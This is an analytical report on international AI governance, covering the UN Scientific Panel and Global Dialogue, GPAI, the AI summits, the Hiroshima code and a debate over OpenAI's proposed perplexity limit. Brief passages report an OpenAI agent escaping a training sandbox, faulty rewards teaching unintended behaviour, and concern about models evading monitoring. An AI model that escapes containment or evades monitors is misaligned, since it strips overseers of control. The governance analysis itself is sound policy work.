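The first revision came closest to what developing countries wanted. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the revision would have created a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly, where states could discuss the Panel's work. The plenary would have had no power to approve or reject reports. The second revision removed it 20 days later and added the requirement that reports be "non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The co-facilitators described parts of the new text as "bridging proposals" in a covering letter (United Nations, 2025).

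The second revision drew complaints from opposite directions. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), written from a human rights perspective, called it a "clear regression" because it gave states more control over appointments. The article also reported that the Group of 77 could not support the draft, because the bloc wanted states to lead and developing countries to receive more help.

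After that, the changes mostly concerned membership and procedure. The third revision made disclosure of interests a requirement instead of a recommendation. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the co-facilitators, sent out the fourth revision on 17 July as the final draft and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. A copy of the UN's document list in *AI governance cooperation* (2025) includes a fifth revision dated 1 August, so at least one government probably objected.

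Richer countries largely got what they wanted on the text of the reports. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Denmark, speaking for the EU when the Assembly adopted the resolution, stressed that the bloc had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. The Group of 77 noted its own "considerable flexibility" and listed a meaningful role in nominations among its priorities. The restored wording on nominations fits that priority, though another government may have asked for it. Developing countries also secured geographic balance, but not the plenary or the power to commission studies.

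The compromise shifted the political dispute from the reports to the people writing them, since governments that cannot edit a finding have more reason to care who writes it. Iran insisted that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", according to Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger*. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

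### What the Panel's record can show

Early evidence from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has worked for less than a year, favours independence on speed and frankness. In its press release on the September brief, the Panel warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". In July, Xinhua quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Governments with large AI industries would probably have resisted both sentences. However, both come from press releases, and the wording of the reports is a better test of frankness.

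Governments have had some influence without a vote. In June 2026 the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) proposed nine topics for thematic briefs, including the environment and the effects of AI on children. The Panel announced plans the following month that covered both, although its members may well have chosen them anyway. The EU also asked how the report would reflect disagreements among members, but the report did not show them. Governments cannot insist on an answer to such questions without a power of approval.

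Developing countries still want closer contact with the experts. Before the first Global Dialogue, the Group of 77 worried that the programme left too little time for exchanges with them. If such complaints continue after the Panel has held several briefings, they will support the view that governments need to be involved as well as heard.

The case for approval would be stronger if governments rejected well-supported findings because they had played no part in them. For example, delegates might spend the 2027 Dialogue disputing facts the Panel had already assessed, or the Assembly might agree to continue the Panel only under a plenary of states. Evidence for independence would include a government acting on a finding it disliked, such as a country with a large AI industry citing the September brief when tightening its rules on agents. If governments simply ignored the findings, that would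 be weak evidence for either side, because they also ignore climate findings they have approved.

The Panel's 2027 report will be another test, because it is due shortly before governments can vote on the Panel's future. If members soften the September conclusions about agents without new evidence, they may be censoring themselves to protect the Panel. That would be worse than an approval session, where outsiders can at least find out which government objected to what.

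The Assembly could also try a lighter procedure the UN already uses for its scientific committee on atomic radiation. Governments supply that committee with data and review its drafts but do not approve them, and the Assembly later acknowledges the reports in resolutions. Pouget and colleagues considered this model less suitable for AI because radiation science is relatively stable and the committee avoids economic questions. Even so, a resolution on each of the AI Panel's annual reports would make governments take a public position on the findings without changing the scientists' text.

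## What have forums for discussing AI achieved?

Years before the UN negotiations, Canada and France tried to create an IPCC for AI. Their effort produced a partnership that ran research projects and later became part of the OECD. Meanwhile, governments began to discuss advanced AI at summits, in the G7 and finally in the UN's Global Dialogue.

### From a climate panel to the Global Partnership

In June 2018 Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. They modelled it on the IPCC, according to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*. But the proposed mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, went well beyond scientific assessment and would also have made the panel a forum. The panel would write reports at its members' request, share good practice, bring other AI initiatives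 together and "support and guide" the responsible adoption of AI.

By May 2019, Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest in the panel, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Canada and France wanted to launch it at that year's G7 summit in Biarritz but missed the date. By early 2020 they had renamed it the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and the United States was the only G7 country that had not joined.

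The US government at first worried that the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) would hold back AI with rigid standards or regulations, Science|Business reported at the launch. It changed its mind in May 2020, when it had become more concerned about China's influence on the technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, presented membership as a way to stand with countries that "share and promote our values". GPAI began work the next month with 15 founding members. China was not among them, and it was unlikely to join later because the United States had joined partly to counter it.

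Expert centres in Montréal and Paris coordinated the work, and the OECD ran the secretariat. Canada promised up to C$15 million over five years, but the other members had not yet said what they would pay. Four working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Yoshua Bengio co-chaired the responsible AI group.

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) produced reports and pilot projects on particular subjects. In 2021, for example, it published recommendations on how governments could use AI against climate change. In 2023 some of its experts proposed that companies release generative models only with a tool for detecting their output. GPAI never became the global point of reference that Trudeau and Macron had first described, which would have regularly assessed the whole field.

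Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) found that GPAI had struggled with its structure, budget and mission. A dispute over hosting, described in a GPAI concept note (2024), finally ended its separate existence. The agreement that placed the secretariat at the OECD was due to expire in December 2023, and the members failed to negotiate a new one. They extended the old one by six months while a group of members worked out two options, a secretariat outside the OECD or a merger with the OECD's own AI work. GPAI's executive council chose the merger in March 2024. Ministers received the final text on 26 June and had two days to object, with silence counting as consent.

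The merged body started with 44 countries, according to the OECD (2024), and kept the GPAI name. New members need the agreement of all existing members and must commit to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Businesses, trade unions and civil society can take part in discussions but not in decisions. Experts still write reports, but member governments must approve by consensus anything published under the GPAI name, which now makes GPAI closer to the IPCC in this respect than the UN Panel is.

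The merger gave GPAI a steadier budget and more members, but it also shows how vulnerable a body is when it depends on temporary hosting. The Safety Report is similarly vulnerable because it still has no permanent host.

### What the AI summits agreed

The host of each AI summit decides whom to invite, and even the name has changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and then the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

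| Summit | Main results | Who signed or joined |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| | A plan for governments to help test models before release | A smaller group of governments and leading developers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first, later 20 |
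| | A statement of intent on cooperation between AI institutes | Ten countries and the EU |
| | A ministerial statement that promised work on thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or the United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on spreading the benefits of AI, with voluntary schemes for sharing tools and experience | About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China |

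Bletchley has the best record. It led to the Safety Report, and the United Kingdom and the United States used it to announce the first AI institutes, which both later tested some models before their release. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). These agreements roughly match the testing plan made at Bletchley, but each is between one government and one company, and the two sides might have reached it without a summit.

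In Seoul, the companies made more specific promises than governments have made at any of the summits. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. A company that could not do so would not develop or deploy the model. Several signatories published on time and others were late. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories did neither that year.

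The Seoul statement of intent led to an international network of AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The ministers' promise on thresholds had much less effect. They hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, but the statement adopted there contains no thresholds.

The French hosts of the Paris summit gave more attention to jobs, investment, the environment and AI in the public interest. The United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's statement, complaining that it was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The most tangible product was Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI projects that governments, philanthropists and companies launched with an initial $400 million. The foundation may do a lot of good, but it was not designed to make frontier models safer.

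The New Delhi summit's declaration attracted the most signatures and was the least demanding. Developers at the summit also promised to share aggregated data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. The second promise addresses the language gap that the UN Panel later described, but it is too early to say whether the companies have kept it. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

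Across the four summits, the texts became less specific about frontier risks as the number of signatories grew. Four meetings are too few to prove that the growth in signatories caused the change, especially since the hosts had different priorities and the US government changed between Seoul and Paris. But the pattern is what one would expect if each added signatory wanted some sentence softened.

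### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 countries began their own process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October, days before the Bletchley summit, they published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its eleven points include testing for risks before and after release, reporting publicly on what systems can and cannot do, protecting models against theft, sharing information about incidents, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

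There was originally no way to tell who followed the code. In February 2025 the OECD therefore opened a reporting scheme, in which organisations answer a common set of questions about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms, but no major Chinese developer did.

The OECD does not check whether companies' answers are true, and companies lose nothing by not taking part. The scheme is still more useful than a signed declaration, because readers can compare companies' answers to the same questions, and a regulator or journalist who later learns of a lapse can hold the company to its published account. It is also weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because a company can report fully without saying what would make it hold back a model.

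The G7 governments updated the scheme in May 2026. The new version uses more sources of data, and its supporters are encouraging companies to adopt the OECD's existing classification of AI incidents, according to Tanner and colleagues. A month later the G7 leaders met executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies at Évian, but their final texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. The scheme can probably survive this lack of interest because the OECD has permanent staff to run it. But without political attention, companies that have not reported will feel little pressure to start.

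### The first Global Dialogue

Unlike the earlier forums, the Global Dialogue is open to every UN member. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, it meets for up to two days a year alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. It must include a segment for ministers, a presentation by the UN Panel and discussions of particular themes. Like the Panel, it may not deal with military AI.

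Organisers spent six months consulting governments and others before the Geneva meeting, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A forum in which governments make the final decisions is therefore likely to give more time to computing power, skills and access than many of its other participants would like.

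More than 3,000 people attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government took part. The figure of 4,200 that a co-chair gave at the closing session counts everyone who registered.

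The programme had a plenary session on each of four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. Ministers and other officials then read out national statements, and the last discussion, called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", compared existing initiatives. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Network Initiative, a coalition concerned with free expression and privacy, welcomed the choice of two small countries as a move away from the Western states that usually dominate such forums.

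Much of the meeting consisted of prepared speeches, but UN agencies also used it to launch an expanded online catalogue of their AI work, with a new section on training and fellowships. The figures they presented appear in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the final sessions. Only 87 of 623 initiatives involved more than one UN body. The agencies offered far more tools and research papers than training courses, although governments had asked most for capacity-building. The catalogue will help officials find existing resources, but it does not add any courses.

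### What the summary included and left out

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It speaks in their name, so governments did not have to agree on it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces its four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
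- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring everyone together.

Hardly any government would object to these points, and none of the points includes a deadline, a sum of money or an obligation. The safety of advanced models was one of the four themes in Geneva, but the list has no separate point on it and covers it only through the general reference to risks.

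The two people who had led the safety discussions wanted much more. They were Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI. *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), which they wrote two weeks after the summary, argued that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. It also called for developers to publish their safety protocols, and for someone to monitor and report incidents. None of these proposals is among the four convergences.

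Civil society groups had wanted the summary to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and systems that increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The four points contain no prohibitions. A prohibition on lethal military uses was never realistic because the Assembly had excluded such uses from the Dialogue. The other proposals fell within the Dialogue's mandate, but some governments use biometric mass surveillance themselves.

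Even the agreement on human rights is weaker than it appears. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) examined the statements delegations submitted. The statement from the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and those from Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in international human rights law. The co-chairs could report agreement that rights matter because nobody had spoken against them, but that does not mean most countries had asked for them.

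The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", in a passage quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. Those are most of the subjects a governance agreement would have to settle.

### "Common understandings" in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because the General Assembly has asked them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact later that year.

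The wording is weaker than in the draft before the UN General Assembly in July 2025, which called for "negotiations" on a "declaration" that companies and other groups could also have endorsed. The final resolution calls for consultations instead, and drops both the declaration and the invitation to others to endorse it. Companies can still submit their views, but they would not be parties to whatever governments agree. A developer could therefore ignore the understandings without breaking a promise, whereas one that signed the Seoul commitments would break its word by ignoring them.

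The resolution does not specify what form the understandings should take or how many governments must agree to them. The understandings could be a short text adopted by consensus, a list attached to the next summary, or an oral report that governments had found some common ground. If the co-chairs insist on consensus, the result may be close to the four points from Geneva.

The protection of children and access to AI for poorer countries look like the most promising subjects, and neither requires governments to agree on how dangerous frontier models are. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) singles out the protection of children among the themes in the first summary. According to EJIL: Talk!, access for poorer countries is the one recurring theme that suits the UN's mandate and could produce real commitments, if governments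 also gain the ability to set conditions on that access.

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora suggest that the UN could include safety as well by assembling a common baseline from existing texts, such as the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, the OECD's principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. This would save time and avoid a new argument over every sentence. But most UN members had no part in writing the Hiroshima code or the Seoul commitments, so some may resist a baseline that others wrote.

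The Dialogue's future, like the Panel's, depends on the 2027 review. The resolution describes the meeting as annual but schedules only the first two. Participants at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues took this to mean the Dialogue has a mandate for just one more session.

### The case for a forum that only discusses

Some people think the UN should not aim for agreements at all. Nabil (2025) makes the fullest case for this view in *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role*, a submission to the diplomats designing the Dialogue. Nabil works at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, an American think tank that generally favours limited government, but much of the argument would also appeal to people who want stricter rules.

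Most AI initiatives bring together countries that already think alike, which makes decisions easier. The UN is one of the few places where countries with very different political systems and levels of development can debate AI. Nabil argues that the UN would waste this advantage by seeking binding rules, because it cannot enforce them and its members are too varied to agree on them. A failed attempt would damage its credibility and distract it from more modest work that it could do well.

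Nabil wants the Dialogue to lead to action as well as discussion. Officials who meet there could make agreements in smaller groups, inside or outside the UN. For example, two countries could let each other's companies use their regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. UN working groups could provide model texts for such schemes. Where a topic is narrow and enough countries agree, the Dialogue might even help them adopt guidelines, but that should not be its main purpose. Small and medium-sized developing countries would gain the most, because they have few regulators and other forums often leave them out.

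The history of the summits partly supports this reasoning. The Bletchley declaration was not binding, but governments and companies made useful arrangements alongside it. However, few countries attended, and they included those with the leading developers. The Dialogue in Geneva offers less support so far. In the same week, the ITU's AI for Good summit hosted the first meeting of a commission of about 44 heads of state, UN officials and technology executives, and a Chinese research academy launched a plan there to pool methods for evaluating foundation models. AI for Good is a separate event that has run for years, so these results show what officials and companies can do when they are in the same city, but not what the Dialogue added.

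Nabil's argument is weakest on risks that cross borders. Nabil would leave most decisions to national governments, which works well for AI in schools or hospitals. But a country without frontier developers cannot protect itself in the same way from a model released abroad with poor safeguards. It needs the governments with authority over frontier developers to act, and a debate in New York does not oblige them to.

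### Do these forums produce too little?

Such meetings are often criticised for using up time and money and changing nothing. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) named a lack of funding, rivalry between the United States and China, and the lack of any means of enforcement as the main challenges for the new UN bodies. After Geneva, some participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues found the Dialogue too abstract. EJIL: Talk! warned that dialogues should not be "concurrent monologues". That phrase fairly describes the two-day Dialogue, because most delegations read out prepared texts.

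Defenders can point out that a first meeting had to establish the process before it could produce anything else. Several participants in the same discussion saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance. CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI* explains that many of the countries behind the Dialogue value it for its legitimacy, because the UN is the only platform in which every country can take part. The Dialogue also gives these countries a place to object if smaller groups make AI rules that affect them.

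Inclusion is a real benefit, but it is easier to achieve than agreement and can make agreement harder to reach. The Center on International Cooperation calls this the central tension of any universal process. Inclusion also depends on countries being able to attend. Meetings in Geneva and New York are expensive for many delegations, and some participants have trouble getting visas. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose a trust fund like the IPCC's to pay for participation, which would cost less than most other improvements under discussion.

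A second defence is that forums help bring about decisions that people later credit to someone else. This is plausible but very difficult to test. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. The clearest evidence that Seoul mattered is that several other companies published their first frameworks close to the Paris deadline.

The results that lasted had funding, a deadline or someone responsible for them. The Safety Report had a chair and a government that paid for its secretariat. The AI institutes had national budgets, the Seoul commitments had a deadline, and the OECD collects the Hiroshima reports. Nobody had clear responsibility for the ministers' work on risk thresholds, which lapsed within a year. GPAI had experts, centres and a respectable list of projects, but its members could not agree on a permanent host for its secretariat.

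By this standard the Dialogue still falls short. At the closing session Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, said that "practical mechanisms" were missing, not principles or ambition. He relayed a challenge from one of the discussions for governments to come to New York with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments". The new co-chairs could ask each government that proposes a common understanding to say who will carry it out, by when and with what money. Many of the proposals would probably fail this test, but the co-chairs would find that out before May.

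## What is the case for a forum limited to foundation models?

A smaller forum than the Global Dialogue could focus solely on foundation models. Governments, frontier developers and independent scientists would meet a few times a year, and at short notice after a serious incident. The forum would have no scientific panel and would rely on outside assessments.

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described existing venues for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The AI summits, the G7 process and the developers' separate testing agreements with the American AI institute all fit that description.

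The case for starting small is mostly practical. The UN Panel first met 14 months after governments began negotiating its terms. A forum could skip most of that work because it would not appoint experts or approve a report. Two teams of scientists already publish annual reports on advanced AI, with shorter updates in between, so a third team would add little. A few staff could arrange the meetings, circulate other bodies' findings and keep a record. The developers are few enough to meet together, since only 20 companies have signed the Seoul commitments and only a handful have trained a frontier model.

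### Who has proposed something similar

Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 come close to this design, though most are more ambitious or leave out some of the participants. On 22 September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that they also wanted countries to share incident reports and suggested that the UN might back the new body. Mandatory testing requires laws and inspectors, which a forum lacks, but governments would first need somewhere to negotiate the terms.

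Speakers at the UN Security Council the next day named tasks better suited to a forum, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities with governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, favoured narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

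OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it, Anthropic and Google were working on their own standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight and were now copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees that authority and can reject its rules. No international agency could supervise AI companies in the same way, so a forum might be the only place where governments jointly examined the companies' standards.

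The British plan comes closest in its choice of governments. The United Kingdom will chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its leaders to approve an agreement on AI safety at their summit in Manchester. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would provide for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *英国首相警告AI发展已至“临界点”，拟推动G20达成全球监管协议* (2026), adds that Burnham wants experts to have access to AI systems. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the attempt but warns that it needs the United States and China. The compact would be an agreement rather than a forum, but someone would have to receive the incident reports, and the G20 has no permanent secretariat to do it.

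### What the forum would discuss

Incident notification would be a good first subject because it depends more on agreed procedures than on agreed values. Members would have to define an incident. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox meant to contain it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A definition based on harm would exclude such an escape if it harmed nobody outside the company, but other developers would want to know about it because their own agents might do the same. Members would also have to decide who sees which details, because a full report could show attackers how to exploit an unrepaired flaw.

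They could also agree on a common way to report evaluation results. If developers and AI institutes always gave the success rate along with the length of a task, figures as different as those in the 2026 Safety Report and its press release would no longer confuse ministers. The same rule could cover which tools the model had, how many attempts it made and which languages the testers used.

Planning for a dangerous release would be harder. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can restrict access or withdraw the model, but one that has published the weights cannot recall them. Governments would then have to focus on warning hospitals, banks and power companies and getting software flaws fixed. The forum could settle in advance who calls whom and which AI institute examines the model. It could then meet within days, whereas the Global Dialogue's dates are fixed months ahead.

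Shared capability thresholds are the most ambitious item. Governments and developers would agree on a level of capability that no company should pass until it has adequate safeguards. Two leading developers began discussing such a threshold in public in November 2026 and soon ran into technical problems that diplomats could not have resolved alone.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits and not cross them until people were better able to understand and monitor AI. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had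 enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, as a measure.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Testers then give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They take the logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign:

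log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. Researchers also call this score the pretraining loss. A perfect predictor would score zero, so lower is better. A limit on capability is therefore a score that developers promise not to go below.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives several of the scores OpenAI published. The last column of the table converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

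| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Level below which major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity began | 0.80 | 45% |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% |

These seemingly small differences have accompanied large changes in what models can do. Unlike results on many standard tests, the score has stayed informative as models improved. It also does not require guessing which dangerous ability to test for. Pachocki admits he does not know what capabilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

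### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but identified three drawbacks to using the proposed measure as a limit.

The score leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems or behaving as they want. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

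Developers could also get around the limit. Kaplan argues that a company could change its training so that the score became worse but the model did not, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a highly capable model that never produces the letter "Z". It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and no limit would restrict it. An inspector would easily notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

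Kaplan also worries that the limit might make development riskier. Companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also says companies could use the delay to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues add that someone might steal these methods before they are used, or that capabilities might jump when the limit ends.

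Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what governments worry about, but they are harder to define and depend more on the company's internal information.

### Why such talks need technical judges

Even a simple comparison between two companies can mislead. Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 1,200 for each. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, the first company's model scores 0.92, about the same as GPT-4, while the second's scores 0.71 and appears to be on the verge of new transformative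 capabilities.

The remedy is to test every company on the same passages and divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment was not difficult, and Larsen and colleagues agree that a third party could prepare a shared test set. But a minister who saw only 0.92 and 0.71 would not know that the figures needed adjusting. The companies' interests also differ, because an unadjusted limit would affect Anthropic sooner.

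Detecting evasion takes more work. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities reappear. Some cases would still be debatable. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train its model to fill gaps in a text instead of predicting the next token. Judging such a case would require expertise and access to the raw pretrained model, which outsiders usually cannot examine if the model is closed.

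Judges would also have to decide when developers could pass the limit. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming development would be safe. The agreed thresholds that Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want for new releases would raise the same questions about what the tests measure and what counts as passing.

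Kaplan answered Pachocki within 12 days, and both companies published data that developers rarely share. So rivals do not always need a forum to hold technical talks. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one broke it. Larsen and colleagues think even a limit on perplexity alone would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party acted as judge. Governments could use a forum to choose that third party and insist that companies give it access.

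### Narrow or broad scope

A narrow remit would save a lot of time. The Global Dialogue in Geneva had 163 delegations. If each had spoken for three minutes, their statements would have taken more than eight hours, whereas 25 delegations would need 75 minutes. Governments could also send specialists instead of generalist diplomats, and the same people could return to an unfinished technical question at the next meeting.

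A forum restricted to foundation models would produce these gains only if it also limited the questions it discussed, for example to incidents, thresholds, evaluations and dangerous releases. Foundation models affect jobs, schools, languages and access to computing power, so without that limit the forum's agenda could still be as long as the Dialogue's, and its members could not work quickly.

A forum limited to foundation models would leave out much of what many governments care about, above all capacity-building. A country with few data centres may learn little of use from a debate about the next frontier model. It may have more to gain from task-specific AI, meaning systems built for one kind of work. The UN Panel finds that such systems bring measurable benefits when the task is well defined, the data exist and institutions can use the system. Foundation models are still the main topic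 of the Panel's report, so a forum devoted to them would reinforce an existing imbalance.

A forum limited to foundation models would also miss some dangers. AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, is a specialised scientific system, not a general-purpose model. Scientists use it for valuable research, but a similarly specialised system for designing toxins would fall outside the forum's remit, however dangerous it was.

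Some concerns of poorer countries fit within a safety remit. For example, the forum could ask developers to report safety test results for languages with little training data. This would give these countries a practical reason to take part, though it would not provide the skills and computing power they want. A narrow forum is therefore easier to defend while the Global Dialogue continues to deal with access and development. If governments let the Dialogue lapse in 2027, they would face strong pressure to widen the smaller forum, which would then lose much of its speed.

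### Drawing the boundary

A loose definition of foundation models is enough for general discussion, but a forum would need to know which models developers should report on. The usual approach is a threshold of training compute, which the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Compute is a practical measure because it depends on physical chips from a small number of suppliers, and it tends to rise with capability.

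Researchers disagree widely about where to set the threshold. The treaty proposals in the review set their first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and an American executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. The lowest of these thresholds would cover GPT-3, a model from 2020, while the highest would miss some of the best models now available. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

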